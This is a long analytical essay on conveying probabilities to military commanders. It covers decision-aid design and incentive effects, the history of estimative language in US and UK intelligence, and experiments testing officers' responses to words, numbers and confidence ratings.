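The worked example assumes that the commander knows nothing beyond what the aid shows. Suppose the aid gives two attacks chances of success of 0.55 and 0.05, and a lookout makes a report that is three times as likely if an attack would succeed as if it would fail. A commander who has the plain numbers can combine them with the report to get 0.79 for the first attack and 0.14 for the second. Both the force and the bold commander would make only the first attack.

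The two-message aid labels both attacks "below 0.60". The lookout's report raises the implied probability for each from 0.30 to 0.56, so the bold commander makes both attacks. A commander with no boldness reward, whose threshold is 0.60, makes neither. Each commander makes a mistake because the aid left out the number, even though the unrewarded commander had no bias to correct. Kamenica and Gentzkow show how a sender can allow for a receiver's private information, but the sender has to plan for every response that information might produce.

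A fixed line also works only if the stakes are fixed. If the loss from failure were 10 instead of 60, the force's threshold would be 10/50, or 0.20, and an aid that still drew its line at 0.60 would discourage worthwhile attacks. The commander also can't use the messages to choose between two targets that both read "above 0.60". If the outcome depends on both identifying the target correctly and striking it successfully, and the aid reports each probability only as "above 0.60", their product could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.

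For decisions about how much or how many, the plain number may be the better choice even if the designer wants to restrain the commander. Suppose a commander always sends two more aircraft than the force would like. Vaguer advice would add errors in both directions, and the commander would still send two too many on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow reach the same conclusion in an example about a lobbyist who funds research to influence a politician. If the lobbyist's preferred policy responds strongly enough to the facts, full disclosure is best, however extreme the lobbyist's leaning. The argument for a line therefore applies mainly to yes-or-no decisions.

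### Blame for failing against advice

Shading and coarse messages change what the commander believes. A service could instead change what the commander stands to lose, by adding a penalty for attacking against the aid's advice and failing. This requires a log of what the aid advised. With an extra penalty of 50, the bold commander's sum after advice to hold back is

40p + 20 − (60 + 50)(1 − p) = 150p − 90,

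which is positive above 0.60. The commander has the plain number and now uses it as the force would. For a penalty of any size D, the threshold is (40 + D)/(100 + D).

If the service raises the penalty further, to 150, the threshold for attacking against advice becomes 0.76. This makes no difference if the commander knows only what the aid knows, because the aid never advises holding back above 0.60. But it can do harm when the commander knows more. For example, the aid might give a probability of 0.50 and advise holding back, and the lookout's report might then raise the probability to 0.75. An attack would now be worth 15 points to the force, but the commander over-defers to the aid, following its advice despite knowing it is mistaken.

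*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models people under this kind of pressure. A judge or doctor chooses between a safe and a risky option after seeing a recommendation, and suffers an extra loss for any error made by going against it. The larger the extra loss, the more often people comply, until they overrule the algorithm only when they are certain. If the user and the designer otherwise want the same thing, the extra loss can only make decisions worse, because it discourages users from acting on information the algorithm lacks. Decisions can even be worse than they would be with no recommendation. But the paper notes that pressure to comply may help when the user's aims already differ from the designer's, as the bold commander's do.

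They also consider a flat penalty for every departure from advice, whatever the result. In the worked example, a flat penalty of 20 would cancel the boldness reward just as well as the penalty of 50 for failure. But if the flat penalty exceeded 60, the commander would obey advice to hold back even when certain that an attack would succeed. A penalty for failure alone never has this effect, because a commander who is certain of success doesn't expect to incur it.

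The pressure may exist without a formal penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess derive it from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, by assuming that people treat the recommended option as their starting point. Loss aversion then strengthens whatever advice the commander receives. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains. With that estimate, the bold commander's threshold in the worked example is exactly 0.60 after advice to hold back, though that exact result is a coincidence because the example's points are invented. After advice to attack, the threshold falls to about 0.23, because holding back would now mean giving up a victory that the commander already had in mind.

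Institutions usually blame one kind of departure from advice more than the other. A judge who jails a harmless defendant against advice rarely faces criticism, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if free. An armed force that treats inaction as the worse error might instead blame the cautious departure more. Suppose a commander with no boldness reward faces an extra penalty of 50 for holding back against advice to attack when the attack would have succeeded. After such advice, the commander will attack if the probability of success is above 60/150, or 0.40, the same threshold as with the original reward for acting.

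For users who fear blame, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest an aid that shows nothing when the evidence is close to the threshold, so that they can use their own knowledge. This would not help the bold commander, because silence about cases between 0.40 and 0.60 implies a probability of about 0.50, and the commander would attack as before.

### Commanders who want to look able

Fear of blame makes people follow advice, but ambition can make them reject it. *Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy, 2005) shows how, using a model of judges who want a reputation for ability. Each judge has a private reading of the case and a set of earlier decisions that point one way. Suppose the earlier decisions are right 70% of the time, and a judge's own reading disagrees with them. A judge whose readings are right 90% of the time should overrule the earlier decisions, because they now have only a 21%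 chance of being right. A judge whose readings are right 60% of the time should follow them, because they still have a 61% chance.

Able judges therefore have good reason to overrule more often, and observers come to see overruling as a sign of ability. Weaker judges then overrule too often to look able. The same could happen when people overrule an aid instead of earlier decisions. A captain who is right 60% of the time and always overrules the aid when they disagree will usually be wrong in those cases, but will look like the captain who is right 90% of the time until someone checks the results.

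In Levy's model, appeals provide that check. A reversal reveals the mistake, which deters the weakest judges from fully copying the ablest. Levy also finds that judges decide better when their evaluators learn the truth only through appeals than when they can learn it in every case. Judges who contradict earlier decisions are appealed more often, which makes showing off riskier. A navy that investigated overrides more often than compliance might discourage showing off in the same way, though too many such investigations would bring back the over-deference that comes from blame.

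Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds that career-minded decision makers in general show the same tendency to contradict too often. Some avoid consulting advisers altogether, even though the advice is free, and a commander might likewise ignore a display. Advisers who care only about the outcome also slant their recommendations, because they expect the decision maker to contradict them. Well-meaning human advisers might therefore shade their advice too.

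Some evidence suggests that people worry about looking dependent on AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour platform that randomly varied whether personnel evaluators could see how much workers relied on AI. This visibility could deter workers from using AI and so worsen their performance. The workers feared that relying on it would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgment. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) argues that such worries can affect people even when neither pay nor reputation is at stake. Online workers aren't officers, but officers in a service that prizes confidence have at least as much reason for this fear.

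Other models of reputation predict conformity. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (2015) traces the idea to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1936 that failing conventionally is better for one's reputation than succeeding unconventionally. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) shows how both predictions could be right. In its model, managers who don't know their own ability follow the herd, while those who know enough about it contradict the herd too often. If officers learn their ability over their careers, the model implies that junior officers will defer too much and senior officers too little.

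Concern for reputation can also discourage action. In the model of *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), an adviser who recommends the safe course reveals nothing about their ability, so their reputation stays the same. If an adviser is only just confident enough to recommend a risk, doing so will on average hurt their reputation, so advisers don't recommend some worthwhile risks. Concern for reputation can instead encourage action when people have to act to get noticed. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* cites work by Amil Dasgupta and Andrea Prat in which career concerns make unskilled fund managers trade to stand out.

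### Which reward predicts which error

These models make different predictions, which become visible once advice to attack is separated from advice to hold back.

| What affects the commander's career | Likely error after advice to attack | Likely error after advice to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for attacking | Over-deference | Discounting |
| Credit for independent judgment | Discounting | Discounting |
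| Blame for failing against advice | Over-deference | Over-deference |
| Blame for failed attacks but not for missed chances | Discounting | Over-deference |

The first row includes a case that a penalty for overriding advice can't fix. Suppose the aid gives an attack a 0.70 chance of success and advises it, but the lookout's report is now three times as likely when an attack would fail as when it would succeed. The true chance of success is then about 0.44. Attacking would lose the force 16 points on average, but the bold commander attacks because 0.44 is above their threshold of 0.40. No penalty applies, because the commander followed the aid's advice, and they can cite that advice as an excuse if the attack fails.

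A reward for winning should produce the same errors as a reward for attacking, but more weakly. A reward for appearing certain may not change the threshold at all. It is more likely to make the commander leave the probability out when briefing others, so the next person in the chain can't use it.

A service that measured only how often its commanders overrode the aid could easily misread the result. If the aid advised attacking as often as holding back, commanders who overrode 40% of the advice to hold back and none of the advice to attack would have an overall override rate of 20%. Commanders who overrode 20% of each kind would have the same rate for a different reason. The first group might need different incentives, while the second might need evidence that the aid deserves more trust.

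### Whether an aid may shape its message

Should a designer who knows that commanders lean towards attacking adjust what they see, or does the aid owe them the plain number?

The argument for adjusting the stated odds is that the people a bad attack would harm, such as the crew and any civilians nearby, have no reason to accept a greater risk so that a commander can collect a private reward. Showing the commander an accurate number may not protect them. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues that people differ so much in how they take advice, even when the AI displays its confidence, that only advisers tailored to their users will reliably help. A human chief of staff tailors advice in a similar way by stressing the dangers to a rash commander, and many officers would call that good staff work.

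The main objection to shading is that it gives a false figure to the person who must answer for the order. Under the law of armed conflict, commanders are judged on the information they had at the time. If an aid secretly changed that information, the commander would be responsible for a judgment that the designer had partly made. Commanders may also use the same figure for other decisions. Subtracting 0.20 from the probability that a contact is hostile might prevent a rash attack, but it might also convince a captain that the ship need not prepare to be attacked.

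Shading also fails Immanuel Kant's publicity test (1795), under which a policy that affects other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only in secret. The shading may not stay secret anyway, because a commander with access to a second system could compare the two and discover it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser who designs a recommendation to shift a client's decision, knowing that the client may also consult an outside AI assistant.

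The two-message aid avoids most of these objections, since its messages are true and it works even when the commander knows why the designer chose them. But it still withholds a number that the commander might need. McLaughlin and Spiess also recommend withholding some scores, but to let users act on their own knowledge, whereas the two-message aid does it to stop the commander from acting on a preference. Offering the exact number on request would not solve the problem, because a bold commander who saw "below 0.60" would ask for it every time, and the aid would again show plain numbers.

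Both sides of the argument assume that the boldness reward is a bias. The service might reply that it tolerates some rash attacks because a habit of initiative wins wars. In that case, the designer's 40 and 60 leave out part of what the force values, and correcting for the reward would overrule the service's own policy. If the service agrees that the reward does harm, it could reduce the reward directly, without hiding anything from its commanders, but it can't control every source of the reward. The German pilots who took greater risks after a former comrade was honoured were responding partly to personal rivalry, which a promotion board could not have removed.

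Secretly shading the odds is hard to defend, because it deceives the commander and stops working once the commander finds out. There is a better but narrow case for showing a line instead of a number. It is strongest when a commander has seconds to make a yes-or-no decision, has little information that the aid lacks, and has agreed with the service beforehand on what success and failure are worth. The case is weaker for a captain with lookouts, a helicopter and half an hour, who can put the number to use.

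## The historical record of words for probability in intelligence

A commander can apply a decision threshold only if the adviser has conveyed the probability. Intelligence services have mostly tried to do this with estimative language, a set of standard words such as "likely" and "almost certainly". Since the 1950s, their own staff have documented how often readers take these words to mean something the writer did not intend.

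### A "serious possibility" of invasion

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast on whether the Soviet Union's satellites would invade Yugoslavia that year. It called an attack "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who worked in the office that drafted the forecast, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

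Kent then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for the CIA's internal journal, Kent says this disturbed him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and the board might have been agreeing on words while disagreeing about the facts in the earlier ones too. Vague phrases make it easier for a committee to agree, because people who expect opposite outcomes can sign the same sentence.

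With Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, Kent tried to tie the words to numbers. They began with eleven phrases and gave each its own odds, but soon decided that neither the evidence nor the reader could support such fine distinctions. Their second chart started from the numbers and had five levels:

| Term | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
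| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

On this chart, Kent's own view of Yugoslavia would have been "probable", and his most doubtful colleague's would have been "probably not".

Kent kept "possible" off the chart because he wanted to reserve it for important events that analysts could neither rule out nor put odds on. He also banned adjectives in front of it, such as "serious" or "distinct". Decision aids similarly need a way to show that they have no basis for an estimate. If an aid shows 0.5 in that case, a commander can't distinguish it from a 0.5 based on good evidence for even odds.

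Readers did not always accept that an estimate was impossible. Kent describes officials who asked what the analysts were paid for, or threatened to get the figures from someone less qualified. His office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide nuclear material among weapons, though it did not yet have either. The analysts printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated the numbers from the written caveats.

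Some colleagues laughed at the chart, and others objected seriously. Kent called the objectors "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that phrases like "may well" gave a rough sense of the odds when the evidence could not support anything firmer. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent agreed that this was true and said he deplored it.

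He also noticed a problem that a chart can't solve. If there is a 30% chance of something dangerous, "improbable" is correct according to the chart but sounds like advice to ignore it. Words convey an attitude as well as a number, and a commander may respond to the attitude.

### What readers took the words to mean

A survey in the same issue of the journal tested the poets' last argument. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports the answers of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, State Department and Pentagon. The analysts saw 41 expressions and chose a probability for each, in steps of ten percentage points, or marked it as impossible to quantify. The policy officers answered a shorter version. Wark counted a consensus on an expression if at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one.

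| Expression | Most common answer: analysts | Most common answer: policy officers | Analysts within 10 points | Main range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 90% | 99% | 75–99% |
| Probably | 75% | 70% | 90% | 50–90% |
| Possibly | 50% | 50% | 53% | 10–80% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 70% | 49% | 25–95% |

The mathematicians were right about "probably", "likely" and "almost certainly", which had fairly stable meanings even without a chart. But "serious possibility" was as useless as it had been in 1951, and the analysts' answers for it clustered around two different values.

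Analysts agreed less about sentences with several hedges. In one, from a real intelligence document, a government's comments suggested that it was not committing itself to a single weapon system. Only 18% of analysts came within ten percentage points of the most common reading. Policy officers tended to read words as weaker than analysts did. For "highly likely", the policy officers' most common answer was 80%, while the analysts' was 90%.

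Wark's test for consensus was generous, because two people could differ by twenty points and both count as agreeing. The survey was also informal, and people who disliked putting numbers on words may not have returned it. Real disagreement was therefore probably wider than the table shows.

*Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown and colleagues, 1977), written for the Pentagon's research agency, charts the results of a smaller exercise with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. Each officer read a series of sentences that were identical except for the probability phrase, and gave the percentage he would attach to each one. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on most other phrases. The sample is too small to show how common any particular reading is, but it does show that military training doesn't ensure that everyone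 interprets these phrases the same way.

The CIA veteran Richards Heuer reprinted the chart in his 1999 book on the psychology of analysis. In the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, he says that ambiguous words make it easier for readers to interpret a report as agreeing with what they already think. For a commander rewarded for boldness, this matters more than random misreading would. If one captain reads "likely" as 60% and another as 80%, the errors might average out across a fleet, but they won't if every captain who wants to attack picks the reading that favours attacking.

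### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

The best-known case of a misread probability began early in 1961, when President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to evaluate a CIA plan to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing a force of Cuban exiles. Brigadier General David Gray wrote the report. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts the episode, drawing on Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion.

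The Chiefs agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30%. In the paper they sent to Kennedy, they said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Gray later said they had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. About 1,400 exiles landed in April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days, killing more than 100 and capturing most of the rest. Kennedy resented that his military advisers had not expressed their doubts more clearly. When Wyden spoke to Gray in 1977, the general was still severely troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

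The number might not have prevented the disaster. Gray was speaking sixteen years later, and his account favors the Chiefs by implying that they judged the odds well and only chose the wrong adjective. Their estimate was also for an earlier plan, to land near the town of Trinidad. Kennedy found that plan too conspicuous, and the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, so even an exact 30% would have been an estimate for a different operation.

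We can't know what Kennedy would have done if he had read "30%" instead of "a fair chance". He might have cancelled the landing, demanded more air support, or gone ahead anyway. Cancelling would have meant publicly disbanding a force of armed exiles he had inherited, after he had campaigned against the previous administration for being weak on Cuba. Those pressures acted like a reward for boldness, and they may have lowered the chance of success he required to below 30%.

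Archives also over-represent failures. If the exiles had won, Wyden would have had little reason to ask Gray what "fair" meant, and the misreading would have gone unnoticed. Kent learned about "serious possibility" only because a reader happened to ask. We can't tell from such cases how often readers misunderstand a probability, or how often the misunderstanding matters.

### From a chart on the wall to official bands

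Kent never persuaded his office to print the chart in its estimates, partly because no drafter could tell the director of the CIA that a phrase he had just written broke the rules. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) did print the chart for a time, inside the covers of its estimates.

The DIA then tried using numbers. In *If the Weatherman Can*, a history of the episode, Marchio (2014) traces the pressure for this change to senior Pentagon officials who complained that they couldn't tell how reliable their intelligence was. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director, wondered why analysts couldn't use percentages when weather forecasters did. From January 1976, selected DIA reports included a percentage for the probability that a judgment was right and a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the source material.

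The agency surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages and few liked the letters, so the DIA kept only the percentages. Because only 17% responded, the replies may have come mostly from enthusiasts. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of national estimates found little demand for numbers. Readers were content with "probably" and "likely", even though they admitted that the words meant different things to different people.

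The practice faded within a few years. The archives contain no definitive explanation, but Marchio counts the departure of its sponsors among the most important reasons. Some analysts also worried that a percentage made a hunch look like a measurement. Don Mathis, who took part, blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track whether its judgments proved accurate.

The American estimate of October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons revived the issue. Much of it relied on verbs such as "we judge" and "we assess", which suggest only that a claim is more likely true than not. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to express uncertainty properly. Soon afterwards the National Intelligence Council, which writes the national estimates, began to include a box titled "What We Mean When We Say". The box placed the terms along a line from "remote" to "almost certainly", without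 numbers.

Numbers arrived in 2015 with a revision of Intelligence Community Directive 203, the rulebook for American analysts. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence calls it, requires analysts who express likelihood to use one of two sets of seven terms, each with a percentage band. Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out:

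| American terms | American band | British term | British band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
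| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

Both scales were still current in mid-2026. Amendments to the American directive since 2015 have covered matters such as annual training and the office that handles analysts' complaints, but have not changed the bands. ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive in July 2026. The UK government had recorded no change to its guidance since March 2025.

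The American and British scales don't match. An American analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", and those phrases would probably get different reactions in a joint headquarters. The British scale also has no term for exactly 50%.

For a commander, the width of the bands matters more. In the previous section's worked example, the force wanted an attack only if the chance of success was above 0.60. The American "likely" covers 55% to 80%, so it includes cases on both sides of that line. Combining two judgments widens the range. If it is "very likely" that a target is what it seems and "likely" that a strike on it would succeed, the chance of hitting the right target is anywhere from 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44 to 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, or from "unlikely" to "likely" in the directive's terms.

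The British guidance uses words because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, and a figure like 55% might look more precise than it is. The poets made the same objection earlier, and it has some merit for a human analyst's judgment. It applies less well to a decision aid that has already calculated a number and would lose information by converting it to a word.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built word lists for climate science and intelligence from the way people actually use the words, and readers understood them better than the official lists. But a better list helps only if analysts use it. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former American analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's scale. Analysts wrote "likely"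 and "unlikely" in their ordinary sense, and urgent advice went out by email or telephone. The piece proposes four wider bands to make the scale easier to use. Software would follow the scale every time, but a staff officer summarising its output over the radio might not.

### Confidence as a second scale

The letters that DIA readers ignored in 1976 came back as analytic confidence, a rating of how good the basis for a judgment is. It can distinguish a probability of 0.7 based on fresh radar data from one based on an old sighting.

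American analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. Directive 203 forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers had been confusing the two. The British system has three ratings too, based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. British analysts also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. "Low confidence because the last sighting is forty minutes old; a helicopter could confirm it" is more useful to a captain than "low confidence" alone.

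Analysts themselves have confused the scales for probability and confidence. The American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a legend with fourteen probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less probable, or equally probable but supported by weaker evidence.

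A 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, describes fifteen years of revised guidance that failed to clear up the confusion between likelihood and confidence. The 2007 version of Directive 203 required confidence levels without defining them, so each agency made up its own criteria. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 a deputy director of national intelligence ordered some products to state the two ratings separately. The confusion continued, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. If an AI aid showed "moderate confidence" beside nearly every advisory, its users would soon learn to ignore the rating.

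The scales for probability and confidence overlap, which is part of the difficulty. The paper gives the example of an analyst who says that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but with low confidence. It calls this combination nonsensical because someone with poor evidence usually shouldn't be almost certain. The analyst should already have accounted for the weak evidence by moving the probability towards the base rate.

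Jackisch (2026), from the methodology lab of Germany's foreign intelligence service, turns this overlap into a rule in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*. The estimate starts at the base rate, and analytic confidence determines how far the analyst's own view may move it. Suppose that 20% of similar military build-ups have led to an attack and the analyst thinks the chance this time is 80%. If moderate confidence allowed the estimate to move half the distance, it would be 50%. The reader gets one usable number, but someone must explain that it already accounts for weak evidence, or the reader may discount it again. The captain would still need a separate note to know whether another look was worth the time.

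### Several probabilities for one man

In the spring of 2011, CIA analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had followed a courier there, but nobody had a clear picture of bin Laden. According to *The Finish* (2012), a history of the operation by the journalist Mark Bowden, President Barack Obama's advisers gave him very different probabilities that bin Laden was there. The CIA officer who led the team said 95%, many others said about 80%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Some went as low as 40% or even 30%.

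Obama asked why they were so far apart. Morell replied that the advisers all had the same information but different past experiences. The counterterrorism analysts had recently had a run of successes, while people who had worked on Iraq's supposed weapons had learned to distrust a good circumstantial case. Morell thought the case for those weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence. Obama concluded that the odds were even but still ordered the raid, which found bin Laden.

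By calling the odds "fifty-fifty", Obama discarded some of what his advisers had told him. Their estimates of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% average about 69%, and something like an average was a reasonable summary because they were judging the same evidence. Treating 69% as 50% did not change his decision, because he was evidently willing to act at 50%. If he had needed a 60% chance, the rounding would have stopped him from sending the helicopters.

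It's also unclear what Morell's 60% meant. His comparison with Iraq was about the quality of the evidence, which a confidence rating is meant to convey, but he expressed it as a lower probability. Someone who said "80%, on thin evidence" might have held the same view as someone who said "60%" after lowering the number because the evidence was thin. A president who heard 60% and lowered it again for weak evidence would have counted the same doubt twice. Obama later told Bowden that the probabilities had disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information.

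The spread of estimates did matter in deciding whether to wait. If another month of surveillance might have moved everyone to 95% or to 10%, waiting had some value, which Obama had to weigh against the risk that the secret would leak. If the advisers disagreed only because of their past careers, more surveillance might have changed nothing. Obama could not tell from the percentages which was true, and a commander whose three decision aids give 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 would have the same problem.

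Only a long record of estimates and outcomes could show whose probabilities deserved more trust. The raid's success doesn't prove that 95% was the best estimate, just as the lack of an attack on Yugoslavia didn't prove Kent's 65% wrong.

### What long records show

Few agencies have kept records that allow their forecasts to be scored. The best known is the Canadian record that Mandel and Barnes scored, in which the forecasts were accurate and, if anything, too cautious. This result weakens the argument that intelligence judgments are too imprecise to express as numbers. But the record covers only one unit, and the people who read intelligence may be much less reliable. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and finds that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident.

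Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when a word replaces a number. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon before a certain date. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the band it fell in and calculated how much worse the Brier score became.

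They tried several sets of bands. Verbs like "we judge" amount to two bands, one on each side of 50%. Confidence levels, when analysts use them as if they were probabilities, amount to three. Directive 203 has seven. The average increase in error was:

| Forecasters | Two bands | Three bands | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Untrained, working alone | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
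| Trained, working in groups | 49% | 18% | 0.8% |
| "Superforecasters", the top 2% | 562% | 236% | 6.1% |

The best forecasters lost the most, partly because they had little error to begin with. If someone gives a 98% chance to an event that then happens, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 83%, the midpoint of the highest of three bands, raises the error to about 0.028, which is roughly seventy times as large but still a good score. The medians for superforecasters were much lower than the averages, at 142%, 55% and 1.7%, so a few questions account for much of the loss.

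Friedman and colleagues conclude that vagueness consistently reduces accuracy, and the evidence is strong when forecasts are grouped into two or three bands. This counts against the Cipher Brief proposal, since its four wide bands would probably lose more accuracy than the seven in Directive 203. But the loss under Directive 203 is tiny for most forecasters. The study's forecasters were volunteers predicting events about eleven weeks ahead on average, and a sensor that identifies ships might make finer distinctions than they could.

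The calculation also assumes an ideal reader, who sees "likely" and thinks of 67.5%, the middle of the official band. Wark's policy officers and the NATO officers had no such rule in mind, and the worked example from the previous section shows how much this could matter. There, the force's threshold was 0.60 and the bold commander's was 0.40. Suppose the aid replaces its numbers with the directive's words:

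| How the commander reads the words | Attacks begin at a true probability of | Average value to the force |
|---|---|---|
| No boldness reward, midpoint of each band | 0.55 | 7.9 (8 with numbers) |
| Boldness reward, midpoint of each band | 0.45 | 6.9 (6 with numbers) |
| Boldness reward, top of each band | 0.20 | 0 |

If commanders read the words as the directive defines them, using the words barely worsens results. It even restrains the bold commander slightly, because "unlikely" covers both a 43% chance and a 25% one. If the bold commander instead reads "unlikely" as 45%, the highest figure the official band allows, that commander attacks at true probabilities as low as 20% and could defend each attack by pointing to the chart, but the force does no better than if it had never attacked.

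## Experiments on words, numbers and confidence with security officials

Since 2015, researchers have tested how military officers and security officials respond to probability words, percentages and confidence ratings. Most of the tests took place at war colleges, where mid-career officers study before promotion to senior rank. The participants closely resemble the readers of a military decision aid, but they answered surveys about invented situations, which is less like a commander's work.

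### A hostage rescue in words and in numbers

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested whether percentages make leaders too willing to act on a guess, as opponents of numbers in intelligence reports had feared. They surveyed 208 students at the US National War College and 199 at Air University, which trains officers for the US Air Force. Across the two colleges, 62% were active-duty American officers around the rank of colonel. The rest were foreign officers and civilians from intelligence and other agencies.

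In one scenario, the Islamic State group (ISIS) holds three American aid workers, and analysts have traced them to a compound in Manbij, Syria. Special forces have rehearsed a rescue. Each reader got the odds either in words or in percentages, at random:

| Claim | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% |
| If they are, special forces can bring them out alive | Very likely | 80% |
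| ISIS will wound or kill American soldiers | Even chance | 50% |
| The raid will wound or kill civilians | Unlikely | 35% |
| ISIS will kill the hostages if the raid fails | Almost certainly | 95% |

Readers then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported the raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. At Air University, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Both differences are a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The officers who saw numbers were more hesitant but still favored the raid on average, since 4.52 is above the neutral point of 4.

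The results from the National War College are weaker. Students there judged the raid, a drone strike and a proposal to aid local forces against insurgents, each in one of three versions, with good, middling or poor odds. Support for the middling raid, the version in the table, was 0.92 points lower when the odds were given as numbers. But across all the proposals support was only 0.10 points lower, which chance could easily explain, and none of the other eight versions showed a reliable difference. Only about 35 students saw each version in each format, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

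A larger group of 1,458 online respondents from the general public took the same survey. Their support fell by 0.45 points overall and, like the officers' support, fell most for the middling raid (0.98 points). The evidence that numbers make officers more hesitant is therefore good for one hostage rescue but tentative for other decisions.

Friedman and colleagues found no sign that numbers made officials too eager to act. Numbers did not make good odds more persuasive, and they increased officials' desire for more information. However, in both versions of the scenario, the analysts stressed that their judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. A decision aid that shows only 0.65 gives no such warning, so a commander might still mistake the number for a measurement.

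### What the words had promised

Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers reduced support. The words may have made the raid look better than the numbers did. The researchers had matched each word to a percentage near the middle of its range on a standard scale, but readers attach their own meanings to such words.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked 27 British intelligence analysts how well different percentages fitted common probability terms. The best-fitting values averaged 74% for "likely", 83% for "very likely" and 28% for "unlikely". Someone who read the hostage scenario this way would put the chance of a successful rescue at 0.74 × 0.83 = 0.61. The numerical version implies 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, and a higher risk to civilians. An officer who would approve any raid with at least a 60% chance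 of success would therefore support this one if it were described in words but oppose it if it were described in numbers, even if equally cautious in both cases.

If this explains the result, numbers correct whatever impression the word gave rather than making officers cautious in general, so they could also make a commander bolder. The same British analysts put "almost certainly" at 89%, while the American band for it is 95% to 99%. A commander who needed a 95% chance of success might reject a plan that the aid called "almost certain" to succeed but accept one that it put at 97%.

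Ho and colleagues also checked how often the British analysts' readings fell inside the official bands. The readings fell inside the American bands 53% of the time and inside those of Britain's Defence Intelligence, which then used a different list from today's, 56% of the time. The figure rose to 79% for a list that the researchers had built from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts, partly because the bands at the two ends of its scale were wider and so more likely to contain a reading.

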